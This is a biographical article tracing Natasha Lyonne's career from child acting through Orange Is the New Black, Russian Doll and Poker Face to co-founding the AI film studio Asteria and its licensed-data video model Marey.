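# Natasha Lyonne's career: from acting and directing to co-founding an AI film studio

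## Acting career, from child roles to Poker Face

Natasha Lyonne, born in New York in 1979, is an American actress, writer, director and producer, best known for the television series *Orange Is the New Black*, *Russian Doll* and *Poker Face*. She had been acting for about three decades before she began writing, directing and producing. She also co-founded Asteria, a film studio built around generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from many existing examples to produce new images, video, sound or text, and she has campaigned on AI and copyright.

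### Child and teenage roles

Lyonne's first regular job was on *Pee-wee's Playhouse*, a Saturday-morning children's show. She played Opal, one of the children who visit the playhouse, in six episodes between September and December 1986. According to the Television Academy's short biography, *Natasha Lyonne*, she was six at the time, but she was born in April 1979 and had turned seven by the time the episodes aired. The same year, she had a small uncredited part as the main character's niece in Mike Nichols's comedy-drama *Heartburn*. She then played a few more children's parts, the most visible of which was Polly in *Dennis the Menace* (1993).

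At an Italian television festival in July 2026, Lyonne said she first auditioned at age four and called child acting an "original sin", according to CinemaItaliano.info's *ITALIAN GLOBAL SERIES 2*.

Lyonne began moving into films for adults at 16, when Woody Allen cast her in the musical comedy *Everyone Says I Love You* (1996). She played D.J., the daughter of Allen's and Goldie Hawn's characters, a supporting part in a large cast. That role led to a starring one in *Slums of Beverly Hills* (1998), as Vivian Abromowitz, a teenager whose father keeps moving the family between cheap apartments on the edge of a rich school district. Michael O'Sullivan of *The Washington Post* noted that Lyonne had previously played a string of other people's daughters, and thought that in this film she registered as a person in her own right. The Chicago Film Critics Association nominated her for most promising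 actress.

In 1999, Lyonne starred in the satire *But I'm a Cheerleader* as Megan Bloomfield, a high-school cheerleader whose parents decide she is a lesbian and send her to a camp that promises to make her straight. The film received mixed reviews and only later gained a cult following. She also had a small part that year in *American Pie*, an immediate hit that took more than $230 million at the box office. She played Jessica, a worldly classmate who gives the others advice about sex, and returned to the role in *American Pie 2* (2001) and *American Reunion* (2012).

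### Supporting parts and the New York stage

Neither film turned her into a leading actress in studio pictures. For the next dozen years Lyonne mostly took supporting parts, with an occasional lead in a small independent film, and from 2008 she worked regularly in New York theatre. A selection of the credits:

| Year | Production | Part | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | *If These Walls Could Talk 2* | Jeanne | Television film |
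| 2001 | *Scary Movie 2* | Megan Voorhees | Film |
| 2001 | *Kate & Leopold* | Darci | Film |
| 2001 | *The Grey Zone* | Rosa | Film |
| 2003 | *Party Monster* | Brooke | Film |
| 2004 | *Blade: Trinity* | Sommerfield | Film |
| 2005 | *Robots* | Loretta Geargrinder | Film (voice) |
| 2008 | *Two Thousand Years*, by Mike Leigh | Tammy | Stage, Acorn Theatre |
| 2009 | *The Immaculate Conception of Little Dizzle* | Tracy | Film |
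| 2009–2010 | *Love, Loss, and What I Wore*, by Nora and Delia Ephron | Member of the original cast | Stage, Westside Theatre |
| 2010 | *Tigers Be Still*, by Kim Rosenstock | Grace | Stage, Roundabout Theatre Company |
| 2010 | *All About Evil* | Deborah Tennis | Film |
| 2011 | *Blood from a Stone*, by Tommy Nohilly | Sarah | Stage, Acorn Theatre |

Lyonne did little television in these years. She made guest appearances on *New Girl* and *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit* in 2011 and appeared in two episodes of *Weeds* in 2012. Jenji Kohan, who created *Weeds*, then cast Lyonne in her next series, and that role changed Lyonne's career.

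### Orange Is the New Black

Kohan adapted *Orange Is the New Black* from Piper Kerman's memoir of a year in a women's federal prison. Netflix released its 91 episodes in seven seasons between July 2013 and July 2019. Lyonne played Nicky Nichols, a sardonic former heroin user who is fiercely attached to Red, an older prisoner who acts as her mother. Lyonne had wanted to read for another inmate, Lorna Morello, but by her account the producers already liked her for Nicky and would not let her. Yael Stone, who had auditioned for Nicky, played Morello.

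The Television Academy describes *Orange Is the New Black* as her first show as a series regular. Before it began in 2013, 27 years into her career, her longest run on any television series was six episodes of *Pee-wee's Playhouse*. The show gave her steady work in a single role and a very large audience. She appeared in 81 episodes and directed one in the final season.

Nicky is a recurring character in the first season and joins the main cast only in the second. This explains why Lyonne's first Emmy nomination, in 2014, was for guest actress in a comedy, as ET's *Natasha Lyonne on 'Russian Doll's 13 Emmy Nominations* confirms, even though most viewers would by then have thought of her as one of the leads. Her castmate Uzo Aduba won the award.

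The cast did better as a group. Members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA vote on the Screen Actors Guild Awards, and they gave *Orange Is the New Black* the prize for best ensemble in a comedy series three years running. SAG-AFTRA's *21st Annual Screen Actors Guild Awards* describes this as the first such streak for a streaming series. Lyonne shared in two of the three wins. Published lists of her awards disagree about which two, but the union's own announcements name her among 40 recipients in January 2015 (SAG-AFTRA, 2015) and again in 2017 (SAG-AFTRA, *Outstanding Film and Television Performances Honored*, 2017), and omit her in 2016 (SAG-AFTRA, *Outstanding Film and Television Performances Honored*, 2016). She probably missed the 2016 prize because it was for the third season. The writers moved Nicky to a maximum-security prison early in that season and brought her back in the fourth.

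Alongside the series, she had supporting parts in *Sleeping with Other People* and *Hello, My Name Is Doris* (both 2015), a lead in the horror film *Antibirth* (2016), and small roles in *Honey Boy* and *Ad Astra* (both 2019). She also did frequent voice work, including a main role in the animated series *Ballmastrz: 9009* and a recurring one on *The Simpsons*. In 2019 she starred in *Russian Doll*, a Netflix series she co-created, which brought her three of her five Emmy nominations. In 2021 she played the actress Tallulah Bankhead in *The United States vs. Billie Holiday*, and that March the streaming service Peacock announced *Poker Face*, with her in the lead.

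### Poker Face

Rian Johnson, the writer and director of the *Knives Out* films, created *Poker Face* with Lyonne in mind. He approached her about making a case-of-the-week show together and has said that he tailored the role of Charlie Cale to her. She played Charlie in all 22 episodes, ten released from January to March 2023 and twelve from May to July 2025, and wrote and directed some of them.

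Charlie can tell whenever a person is lying. She used this ability to win at poker until a casino owner caught her and gave her a job as a waitress in Laughlin, Nevada. In the first episode, a friend who works there as a maid is murdered. Charlie exposes the people responsible, and the casino owner promises to have her killed. She leaves in an old Plymouth Barracuda and encounters a death in nearly every town where she stops to work odd jobs.

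*Poker Face* takes its form from *Columbo*, the detective series with Peter Falk. As Telltale TV's *Poker Face Canceled at Peacock, Seeks New Home with New Star* (2025) describes it, the audience watches the murder in the first half of the episode, and Charlie brings the killer to justice in the second. The suspense is about how she will manage it, rather than who the killer is, as in an ordinary whodunit. Writers on the genre call this form an inverted mystery or a "howcatchem".

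Charlie can always tell when someone is lying, but she still has to find out what happened and then prove it, which is harder. In the second episode, "The Night Shift", a mechanic named Jed kills a sandwich-shop worker who has won the lottery, takes the ticket, and hides the body in a passing truck so that suspicion falls on the driver. Jed later tells Charlie that the dead man never won anything. She knows at once that he is lying, but nothing more, so she goes through the garage's security footage and finds that it skips an hour. She then works out that the ticket's serial number does not fit the time at which Jed says he bought it. Jed admits the murder to her because he has learned that she is in hiding and cannot go to the police. He is finally convicted with a recording from another trucker's dashboard camera, which Charlie arranges for other people to hand in.

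Unlike Columbo, who was a police detective, Charlie has no authority and has good reasons to avoid anyone who does, so Lyonne plays a detective who relies on being likeable and nosy. Johnson treated each episode's guest as its star, which attracted well-known actors, several of whom had worked with Lyonne before. Clea DuVall, her co-star in *But I'm a Cheerleader*, played Charlie's sister, and Taylor Schilling, the lead of *Orange Is the New Black*, played an FBI agent.

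Critics liked both seasons. The review site Rotten Tomatoes counted 98% of reviews as positive for the first and 96% for the second, and Linda Holmes of NPR called Lyonne the Peter Falk of her generation. The Television Academy dates her Emmy nomination for lead actress in a comedy to 2023, but some lists give 2024 because the Hollywood strikes delayed the ceremony until January of that year. She was also nominated for a Golden Globe and a Critics' Choice award in 2024. The Television Critics Association gave her its 2023 award for individual achievement in comedy.

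The show's weak point was the chase that gave Charlie a reason to keep moving. Eddy (2026), in *Rian Johnson Confirms That ‘Poker Face’ Won’t Return*, argued that the mobsters and federal agents chasing her had come to feel convoluted by the second season. The makers seem to have had some doubts too. They called off the mob boss pursuing Charlie in that season's third episode and let her settle for a while in New York, but put her back on the run in the finale.

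Peacock decided in November 2025 not to order a third season of Poker Face. The usual explanation is money, based on reporting by Deadline, the trade publication that broke the story. According to Telltale TV, Deadline reported that the show was among Peacock's most viewed, but that its ratings had slipped a little and it was expensive to make. Peacock declined to comment.

TheWrap's *‘Poker Face’ Canceled at Peacock, Rian Johnson to Shop Series* attributed Lyonne's departure, which was separate from the cancellation, to a joint decision by her and Johnson. She would stay on as an executive producer while Johnson looked for a two-season commitment from another broadcaster, with Peter Dinklage as Charlie Cale. After that, a new actor would take over the role every two years. Lyonne and Johnson said in a joint statement that they had been developing the idea since they wrote the second-season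 finale. It was a curious plan for a part so closely fitted to Lyonne. Tony Tost, who ran the second season, had told TheWrap that July that it was "really the Natasha-Rian show".

The proposed version starring Peter Dinklage did not lead to a new season. In November 2026 Johnson told *Variety* that the more he and his colleagues explored it, the less sense it made. *Poker Face Reboot Starring Peter Dinklage Not Moving Forward, Rian Johnson Says* (Nemetz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the show is "at the moment" in "its resting place". The words "at the moment" leave a small chance that it will return, but Johnson has moved on to writing a science-fiction film.

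### His Three Daughters and after

Lyonne's performance in *His Three Daughters*, released between the two seasons of *Poker Face*, is probably her most admired in a film as an adult. Festival audiences saw the film in 2023, and Netflix released it in 2024. It follows three sisters who gather in a New York apartment as their father is dying. Lyonne plays Rachel, who has been living there and looking after him, but whose sisters treat her as something of an intruder. The Chicago Film Critics Association, which had nominated her as a newcomer about 25 years earlier, named her best supporting actress, and she also received a Gotham Award nomination. At the Italian festival in 2026, she said she had loved the set, which had no mobile phones and a crew of only ten, according to CinemaItaliano.info.

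Since then, her screen roles have mostly been small or voice-only. In 2025 she played Rachel Rozman in Marvel's *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* and voiced characters in *Smurfs* and *The Bad Guys 2*. Her 2026 credits include the films *Roommates* and *Klara and the Sun*, in which she plays the manager of a shop that sells robot companions; a voice part in *Pathetic Fallacy*; and one episode of the HBO series *Euphoria*. She told the festival audience that people see her as a character actor, not a star, which is a fair description of most of her film work since 2000 but not of her television work since 2019. The organisers had scheduled her to receive their Maximo Excellence Award the following night.

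## Writing, directing and producing

Before she directed anything, Lyonne had a few producing credits, including *Freeway II: Confessions of a Trickbaby* (1999), as associate producer, and *Antibirth*. She also starred in both films.

Her first film as a director was *Cabiria, Charity, Chastity*, a surrealist short she made for the fashion house Kenzo in 2017. She also wrote and produced it and played a character named Jules. The main character, Chastity, is a vaudeville performer coming to terms with her past. The title seems to be a joke about film history, since Federico Fellini made *Nights of Cabiria* in 1957 and Bob Fosse later staged and filmed a musical version, *Sweet Charity*. Lyonne counts Giulietta Masina's performance in the Fellini film among her favourites and often mentions Fosse in interviews.

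In 2019 she directed "The Hidey Hole", an episode of the final season of *Orange Is the New Black*, where she already knew the cast and crew. In 2020 she directed one episode each of three comedies, *Shrill*, *High Fidelity* and *Awkwafina Is Nora from Queens*. A guest director usually joins a series after others have settled its scripts, cast and look, so these jobs gave her practice at running a set but little control over the work. She had much more control on *Russian Doll*, and the first-season finale she wrote and directed came out before any of these four episodes.

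### Russian Doll

Lyonne created *Russian Doll* with Amy Poehler and Leslye Headland. Lyonne had known Poehler since the 1990s, when she used to watch improvised comedy at the theatre Poehler co-founded. Headland had written and directed *Sleeping with Other People*, in which Lyonne acted. According to the podcast *Talk Easy*, the series took Lyonne seven years to make. Netflix ordered it in September 2017 and released the eight-episode first season on 1 February 2019. Headland was the showrunner, in overall charge of the writing and production.

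Lyonne plays Nadia Vulvokov, a software engineer who makes games. Nadia dies during the night of her 36th birthday party and is suddenly back in the bathroom of her friend Maxine's loft, with the party still going on outside. Every later death returns her to the same bathroom at the same moment. She remembers what has happened, but the other guests don't, so she starts testing explanations. She first suspects that someone laced the joint she smoked and tracks down the dealer. She then looks into the building's history, which leads her to a synagogue.

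In the third episode Nadia meets Alan Zaveri in a falling lift. Alan is also dying over and over, but his loop starts elsewhere, on the day he plans to propose to his girlfriend and she leaves him. He has kept to a strict routine in response, and he resents Nadia for disturbing it. Because he is in a loop too, the explanation can't involve only Nadia or her party.

The two begin working together, and Alan eventually remembers that his first death was a suicide. They come to suspect that the loops began because each of them failed to help the other that night. Their time is limited, because the people around them are steadily disappearing. In the finale, Nadia and Alan return to the first night in separate timelines, where each has to keep alive a version of the other who knows nothing about the loops. Both succeed, and the timelines merge.

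Lyonne told the Television Academy in 2022 that the first season was about self-destructiveness, and about getting from defiance to "some sort of human connection and a way out". The plot follows that description closely. Nadia gets out only by looking after someone else, no matter how long she investigates alone.

Harry Nilsson's song "Gotta Get Up" plays each time Nadia comes back, and paying for so many uses took up a large part of the music budget. Nilsson's estate also limited how often the producers could use it.

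Lyonne took over from Headland as showrunner for the second season. The pandemic halted preparations in March 2020, and filming began a year later. According to the Television Academy, the production took three years instead of nine months. Netflix released the seven episodes on 20 April 2022.

The second season drops the time loop. Shortly before her 40th birthday, Nadia boards a New York subway train that takes her to 1982, where she inhabits the body of her mother, Nora, who is pregnant with her. Nora lost the family's savings, a bag of gold coins, that year, and Nadia tries to get them back. She later travels to Budapest in 1944 in the body of her grandmother, Vera, and recovers valuables that the Nazis took from the family. An older Vera sells them for the same gold coins that Nora will later steal, so Nadia's intervention changes nothing.

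Nadia then makes things worse by carrying her newborn self into the present, which breaks time altogether. To repair it, she has to give up the coins and hand the baby back to Nora. She escaped in the first season by changing what happened, but this time she escapes by accepting that she can't. Lyonne said that, once the characters had worked out how not to die, her question was "how do we go about living?"

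Lyonne had a writing credit on four of the seven episodes in the second season, up from three of eight in the first, and directed three episodes, up from one.

Critics liked both seasons. Each has a 97% rating on Rotten Tomatoes, although Metacritic, which averages reviewers' scores, gives the first 88 out of 100 and the second 79. James Poniewozik of *The New York Times* called the first season lean and wished there were a little more of it, which he said was rare for a streaming series. The most common reservation about the second was that it attempted more and didn't always succeed. The creators said in 2019 and 2022 that they had ideas for a third season, but none has been made.

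The first season of *Russian Doll* received 13 Emmy nominations in 2019. Lyonne was nominated for best comedy series as an executive producer, for lead actress in a comedy, and, with Headland and Poehler, for writing the first episode. *Fleabag* won all three of those awards, but *Russian Doll* won for cinematography, costumes and production design.

Chris Teague won the cinematography award for "Ariadne", the finale Lyonne directed. Ula Pontikos, who shot much of the second season, later received an Emmy nomination for "Nowhen" and an American Society of Cinematographers nomination for "Matryoshka", both directed by Lyonne. The award and nominations are some evidence that she gives cinematographers good material, but the three episodes were a season premiere and two finales, which tend to be the showiest episodes of any series.

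### Poker Face and the crowded frame

By the end of *Poker Face*, Lyonne had directed 11 episodes of television and had writing credits on nine:

| Year | Series | Episode | Lyonne's writing credit | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Russian Doll* | "Nothing in This World Is Easy" | Story, with Headland and Poehler | Leslye Headland |
| 2019 | *Russian Doll* | "The Great Escape" | With Poehler | Leslye Headland |
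| 2019 | *Russian Doll* | "Ariadne" | Sole writer | Lyonne |
| 2019 | *Orange Is the New Black* | "The Hidey Hole" | None | Lyonne |
| 2020 | *Shrill* | "WAHAM" | None | Lyonne |
| 2020 | *High Fidelity* | "Weird... But Warm" | None | Lyonne |
| 2020 | *Awkwafina Is Nora from Queens* | "Paperwork" | None | Lyonne |
| 2022 | *Russian Doll* | "Nowhen" | Sole writer | Lyonne |
| 2022 | *Russian Doll* | "Brain Drain" | With Alice Ju | Lyonne |
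| 2022 | *Russian Doll* | "Station to Station" | With Alice Ju and Lizzie Rose | Alex Buono |
| 2022 | *Russian Doll* | "Matryoshka" | With Alice Ju | Lyonne |
| 2023 | *Poker Face* | "The Orpheus Syndrome" | With Alice Ju | Lyonne |
| 2025 | *Poker Face* | "Last Looks" | With Alice Ju | Lyonne |
| 2025 | *Poker Face* | "The End of the Road" | None | Lyonne |

"The Orpheus Syndrome" is probably the best example of how Lyonne directs, because several of the people who made it have explained what they did. The writers of *Poker Face* had wanted to set an episode in the world of practical effects, the monsters and models that artists build by hand and film. The showrunners, Nora and Lilla Zuckerman, said in SYFY WIRE's *'Poker Face' showrunners on luring Nick Nolte, Phil Tippett for horror throwback* that they gave it to Lyonne because she knew so much about film. She was busy with *Russian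 Doll* and joined the writers full-time only when they began planning her episode. They wrote a full outline together, modeled on Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, and Lyonne and Ju wrote the script from it.

Charlie, Lyonne's character, takes a job with Arthur Liptin (Nick Nolte), a retired effects artist who makes creatures in a barn. Arthur blames himself for the death of an actress who drowned on his film set decades earlier, but Laura (Cherry Jones), the co-founder of his effects company, was responsible. She poisons two colleagues to keep that secret. At a memorial exhibition for the dead men, Charlie plays the surviving footage on a screen behind Laura during her speech. Laura flees through the exhibits and begins to hallucinate.

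Jaron Presant, who shot the episode, described that scene to Brooks in the *American Cinematographer* feature *Poker Face*. Lyonne wanted the audience to feel as disoriented as Laura. The production designer, Judy Rhee, built a long hallway with one end about twice the size of the other. The crew put Jones and the camera on the same wheeled platform, so she stays the same size in the picture while the hall seems to stretch behind her. Shots of the sculptures along the walls gave the editor places to cut in stop-motion footage of the creatures coming alive. Presant also gradually adjusted the film grain during the walk to suggest that Laura is being drawn into her old films.

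The barn scenes are quieter but just as full. Rhee hung creatures from the roof, and Presant often set the camera low so they loomed behind the actors. He and Lyonne's crew repeatedly moved the camera or the props to get creatures into the picture. He used the lighting and the lens aperture to control how sharp the creatures looked, and so how much they distracted from the actor in front of them.

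This is close to what Lyonne says she likes. In Backstage's *How Natasha Lyonne Is ‘Fighting the Good Fight’ to Keep Cinema History Alive* (2023), she spoke of "filling the frame with an abundance of information" and complained of a "sickness around simplicity" in modern filmmaking. She dislikes slick computer-generated images and the motion-smoothing setting on new televisions. She likes visible grain, tilted angles and untidy rooms, and she used slow zooms in the episode in the style of the director Robert Altman. Lyonne studied film and philosophy at New York University but dropped out, and says she learned about cinema by going to Film Forum, a New York repertory cinema.

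Lyonne prepares heavily before filming so that she can be loose on the day. She has her team draw storyboards, write a long shot list and photograph every location from every angle. She described her acting similarly in 2025, telling Alex Peters of *Dazed* that she learns every line exactly as written before she gets to the set, "just to throw them away".

It is harder to say how much of "The Orpheus Syndrome" is Lyonne's alone. Rhee designed the sets, and Presant and his colleague Steve Yedlin had developed the grain effect over years of work on other productions. The stop-motion was by Phil Tippett, who had worked on *Star Wars* and *Jurassic Park* and was the model for Arthur. In TheWrap's *How ‘Poker Face’s’ Stop-Motion Animation Episode Was Brought to Life*, Tippett said he spent several months on the animation and received no notes. He also lent puppets from his film *Mad God* to the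 production, and Lyonne talked him into doubling for Nolte's hands.

Lyonne's influence is easier to see in the performances. Jones nearly turned the part down and said she was miserable on her first day, because the series had not yet aired and she couldn't tell what its style was meant to be. Lyonne reassured her that whatever she was worrying about was why she had got the part.

Reviews of the episode were very good, and some of the praise supports Lyonne's taste for abundance. Saloni Gajjar of *The A.V. Club* thought the mystery was fairly ordinary but credited the sets, props and performances with making the episode one of the series' creepiest. Amanda Whiting of *Vulture* was less enthusiastic and found Charlie almost unnecessary to the story.

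"Last Looks", in the second season, is also about filmmaking. A funeral director murders his wife while a crew shoots a horror film in his funeral home, and uses the set to cover up the crime. Lyonne then directed the series finale, "The End of the Road", from a script by Laura Deeley. South China Morning Post's *Natasha Lyonne on her role in Poker Face season 2* reported that for both episodes she borrowed from Steven Spielberg, who directed an episode of *Columbo* early in his career.

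### Animal Pictures

Lyonne has also tried to control her work by owning a production company, Animal Pictures, which she founded with the actress and comedian Maya Rudolph and the producer Danielle Renfrew Behrens. Some accounts date it to 2019, but TBI Vision's *Apple TV+ inks first-look deal with Natasha Lyonne & Maya Rudolph’s Animal Pictures* gives 2018. Women and Hollywood's *Maya Rudolph and Natasha Lyonne Sign First-Look TV Deal with Amazon* shows that the company signed a first-look deal with Amazon Studios before *Russian Doll* came out, so the earlier date is more likely. Under a first-look deal, a studio or streaming service supports a producer in return for the first chance to consider the producer's projects.

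Animal Pictures' first approved project was *Sarah Cooper: Everything's Fine* (2020), a Netflix sketch-comedy special that Lyonne directed. The company later co-produced *Loot*, an Apple TV+ comedy that began in 2022, in which Rudolph plays a billionaire who leaves her unfaithful husband and takes an interest in her own charitable foundation. Apple then also signed a first-look deal with the company. Animal Pictures made Amazon's *The Second Best Hospital in the Galaxy* (2024–2025), an animated series by Cirocco Dunlap, who had written for *Russian Doll*. Lyonne was an executive producer of the series and voiced Nurse Tup, one of the main characters. The company also has credits on *Russian Doll*, *Poker Face*, *His Three Daughters* and two smaller films from 2022, *Crush* and *Sirens*.

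Animal Pictures produced projects starring co-founders Lyonne and Maya Rudolph, as well as some in which neither appeared. Rudolph left in October 2023. The two said in a joint statement to TheWrap (*Maya Rudolph and Natasha Lyonne Part Ways as Animal Pictures Producing Partners*) that Lyonne would keep the company's name and that they would continue producing their existing projects together. Rudolph later said that running the company had been exhausting and that she wanted to put "quality over quantity".

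In May 2024, Lyonne signed a multi-year first-look deal with Sister, an independent international group that was then producing *Eric* and *Kaos* for Netflix. TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne’s Animal Pictures Signs First-Look Deal With Sister* reported that Sister would help Animal Pictures expand, hire more executives and co-produce its films and series. Sister's chief executive, Cindy Holland, had run original series at Netflix. In a statement about the deal, Lyonne said the industry was at a crossroads and called on artists to "innovate and build the future we want to see".

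The company is based in the old Mack Sennett Studios in Los Angeles, a silent-film building from 1916, according to Marie Claire's *The Art of Being Natasha Lyonne*. Lyonne is the company's chief executive, and she joked that she gave herself the title because it "seemed like a vibe" (Gerut, 2025, *Actress Natasha Lyonne dropped out of NYU and watched movies instead*).

Now that *Poker Face* is over, the company's best-known plans centre on new work by Lyonne. In September 2024 it announced *Force & Majeure*, a series for the British broadcaster Sky that would star Lyonne and Matt Berry. It is also developing *Bambo*, a film Lyonne is to write, direct and produce. Set in the 1980s, it follows a Brooklyn boxing promoter who drags his young daughter along as he tries and fails to become the next Don King. The Peoples Movies' *Natasha Lyonne To Direct, Write And Produce Boxing Movie Bambo* reported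 that production was planned to start in summer 2026 and described the film as her second feature as director, after *Uncanny Valley*.

### An interest in technology

Lyonne's writing touched on technology before she spoke publicly about running an AI studio. She told Peters that "The Orpheus Syndrome" was about the move from analogue to digital and what is lost in it, and that she was interested in the theme of "the human soul in the face of technological evolution".

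In December 2025, Lyonne said that she became interested in technology and science fiction while making *Russian Doll* (Hinchliffe, 2025, *Natasha Lyonne says Tilly Norwood is a ‘fear tactic’*). She was speaking at *Fortune*'s Brainstorm AI conference as a co-founder of Asteria. The connection is not obvious from the plot, since the time loop has no technological cause and the most technical element is Nadia's job. The production used more advanced technology, and for most of the second season's train scenes the crew filmed the actors in front of large LED screens showing moving backgrounds.

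## Co-founding Asteria and planning a film made partly with AI

Lyonne first joined an AI company as an adviser. In May 2024, Eric Day, Benjamin Michel and Nick Confalone launched Late Night Labs, a Los Angeles studio that used generative AI for film and animation. RightsTech's *Filmmakers Launch AI Studio Late Night Labs* (2024) listed Lyonne and the director Angel Manuel Soto among the studio's advisers.

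A year earlier, she had feared that AI would "completely collapse" artists' chances of getting their work seen. The A.V. Club's *Natasha Lyonne wants to pioneer ethical AI with feature directorial debut* also quotes her reason for getting involved anyway. She said AI was already everywhere, so it was better for artists to "help shape this revolution than find ourselves at its mercy".

That September Bryn Mooser, a documentary maker whom the press describes as Lyonne's partner, bought Late Night Labs and built Asteria around it.

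### When Asteria began

Published accounts date Asteria to 2022, 2023 or 2024, partly because Mooser has used the name for more than one kind of company.

The venture capital firm General Catalyst announced Asteria, an entertainment holding company led by Mooser, in *Changing Hearts, Minds, and Policy*. The company, previously called Healing Humanity Productions, was to invest in socially minded films and entertainment technology. General Catalyst did not mention Lyonne or AI there. Feed Me, a business newsletter, dates the announcement to 2023.

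Alexa's *XTR Acquires AI Animation Studio Late Night Labs* reported that Bryn Mooser's documentary company, XTR, had bought Late Night Labs and planned to use its technology to launch Asteria Film Co., an AI studio that would make animation, fiction and non-fiction. Cullins's *A Wannabe ‘Pixar of AI’ is Signing Up Stars* dates the purchase and Asteria's formation to September 2024. Mooser's professional biography, Produced By Conference's *Bryn Mooser*, also gives 2024.

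Fortune, Wikipedia and *Sora 2 Shook Hollywood* (Barmack, 2025) give 2022 as Asteria's founding date, but they don't describe anything that happened that year. The date may refer to the predecessor company. Autumn 2024 is a much better date for the AI studio, since Late Night Labs launched only in May 2024.

It is less clear when Lyonne became a co-founder. In September 2024, Alexa and Feed Me named only Mooser as a co-founder. Late that year, Cullins presented Lyonne as one of the artists with a project at the studio. Lyonne wrote to Cullins that she had "found partners", which sounds more like joining a company than starting one. In December, Deadline (2024) mentioned Lyonne only as an adviser to Late Night Labs.

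An open letter on copyright printed Asteria's name beside Lyonne's in March 2025, and Asteria called her a co-founder when it announced her film in April. Wikipedia says she became publicly known as a co-founder in June, which is too late.

The studio also seems to use the title "co-founder" loosely. Sundance Collab's *Fusing Human Performance and Generative AI with Paul Trillo* lists Trillo, a director of experimental shorts and music videos, as a co-founder, although Deadline had reported him joining as a "strategic partner" in December 2024.

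Mooser is the chief executive. Lyonne's documented work for Asteria consists of advising the company it grew from, developing and directing a film, executive producing a short, and speaking for the studio in public.

### XTR and Moonvalley

Mooser founded XTR in 2019, after selling an earlier documentary and virtual-reality company to Verizon. XTR had produced or financed more than 80 documentaries by 2024, and it ran a free streaming service, Documentary+. XTR launched Asteria, but by December 2024 Asteria owned both XTR and Documentary+, according to Deadline, which described the change as an expansion and rebranding of XTR.

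Mooser told Cullins that the ideal Asteria project would cost less than $10 million, which would let the studio try ideas that a traditional one would find too expensive or too far from its brand. Artists would get a share of the profits. He wanted Asteria to become the "Pixar of AI", and some of its roughly 30 employees had come from Pixar after layoffs there. Barmack reported that by October 2025 Mooser had moved away from that ambition, and that Asteria had about 22 staff and three dozen contractors.

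Asteria developed its main AI model with Moonvalley, an AI research company. Tracy (2024) reported in *Bryn Mooser’s Asteria, research firm Moonvalley unveil “clean” AI tool for filmmakers* that Asteria announced the model on 17 December 2024. The companies call the model "clean", by which they mean it was trained only on licensed or otherwise cleared material. They named it Marey, after Étienne-Jules Marey, a 19th-century French pioneer of motion photography.

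Tracy, Barmack and Fortune all describe Asteria and Moonvalley as partners, but a July 2025 Moonvalley press release refers to "Moonvalley's studio Asteria". According to the notes for The Cinematography Podcast's October interview, *Bryn Mooser and Paul Trillo of Asteria on AI in filmmaking* (2025), Asteria had "recently merged" with Moonvalley. Moonvalley's own description should count for more than a reporter's shorthand, so Asteria probably became part of Moonvalley in 2025. The companies do not seem to have published any terms, and Asteria kept its name.

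General Catalyst, which had backed Asteria, also led an $84 million funding round for Moonvalley in July 2025, bringing Moonvalley's total funding to more than $154 million. Comcast Ventures and the talent agency CAA took part in the round.

Moonvalley then merged with Reka, a San Francisco AI laboratory. Reka (2026) announced in June 2026 that the two would work on "physical AI", meaning models for robots and other machines that act in the real world. Mateusz Malinowski, Moonvalley's chief scientist, joined Reka's research leadership. Reka still listed media among the uses of its models but did not mention Asteria or Marey, so it is unclear who now owns the studio and who will maintain the model.

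Asteria was still operating two months later, when the television station KNBC visited its offices in Silver Lake, Los Angeles. The studio still described itself as "powered by the first clean and ethical AI model", according to KYMA's *Production studio in Southern California embraces AI* (2026).

### How the studio works

Training starts with licensed footage. Engineers repeatedly compare the video model's output with real clips and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. Eventually the model can generate footage that resembles the examples without copying any one of them. Moonvalley says it trained Marey entirely on high-definition video and never on clips uploaded by ordinary users. Filmmakers at Asteria worked with the researchers for six months, and outside partners tested the model for three months.

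Marey went on general sale in July 2025, at $14.99 a month for the basic plan and about $150 for the professional one. At launch, it could generate clips of up to five seconds. Users could set the path of an object or the camera, transfer a movement or pose from one piece of footage to another, and replace part of a picture without regenerating the rest. Moonvalley argued that directors need this kind of control because a written prompt leaves too much to chance.

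Asteria adapts a model to one artist's work for a particular film. The best-documented example is *A Love Letter to LA*, a five-minute animated short that Trillo directed, with music by the Los Angeles musician Cuco. According to Wolters (2025) in *Täglich einen Kurzen*, Microsoft and an agency initiated the short as part of a project on art made with generative tools.

The artist Paul Flores drew 60 original illustrations. According to The Verge's *Hollywood’s pivot to AI video has a prompting problem*, Asteria trained a model on them, used it to generate additional 2D artwork in the same style, and turned that artwork into 3D models for the film's imaginary town. Microsoft's *New experiments in art & AI* also says the team trained custom models on Flores's drawings.

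Sixty pictures would be far too few to train a generative model from scratch. Bielec, who helped train the models, writes in *Cuco — A Love Letter to LA* that the team used LoRAs. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on to a large model, and training changes only the add-on. The large model supplies general patterns of shape and light, so the drawings only have to supply the style.

People did much of the remaining work. Motionographer's *Paul Trillo* puts the team at more than 20 people, and the credits in European Film Awards' *Cuco* include a lead animator and two 2D animators. The team combined hand-drawn animation with 3D work and generated images, then sharpened the result with another company's software. The AI let them fill a whole town with Flores's style without asking him to draw every wall, but the production still needed a fairly large crew for a short film.

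Mooser described similar uses to KNBC in August 2026, including filling out crowds, extending shots, removing unwanted objects and in-betweening (producing the frames between an animator's main poses). He said Asteria does not make AI actors.

### How "clean" is it?

Film Stories' *Uncanny Valley* reports that Moonvalley told The Verge it got all of Marey's training data directly from creators, licensed it and paid them. Mooser told Barmack that the company could document and defend every frame.

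Other descriptions are looser. Fortune says Marey draws on material used with explicit permission or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on certain conditions, usually for free. If so, Moonvalley may not have paid everyone whose work it used. Gerut describes the material as "licensed or cleared", and "cleared" could also cover work that nobody was paid for. These may just be imprecise summaries, but the difference matters to artists who want to know whether "clean" means that the people whose work was used were paid.

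When Moonvalley released the model, it did not name its licensors or say what it paid them. A film studio's lawyers can ask to see Moonvalley's records, but outsiders can't use them to check the claim that the footage was licensed. Licensing still distinguishes the model from those whose developers collected video from the web without asking, and it addresses the most common complaint about generative AI, that it depends on uncredited and unpaid work.

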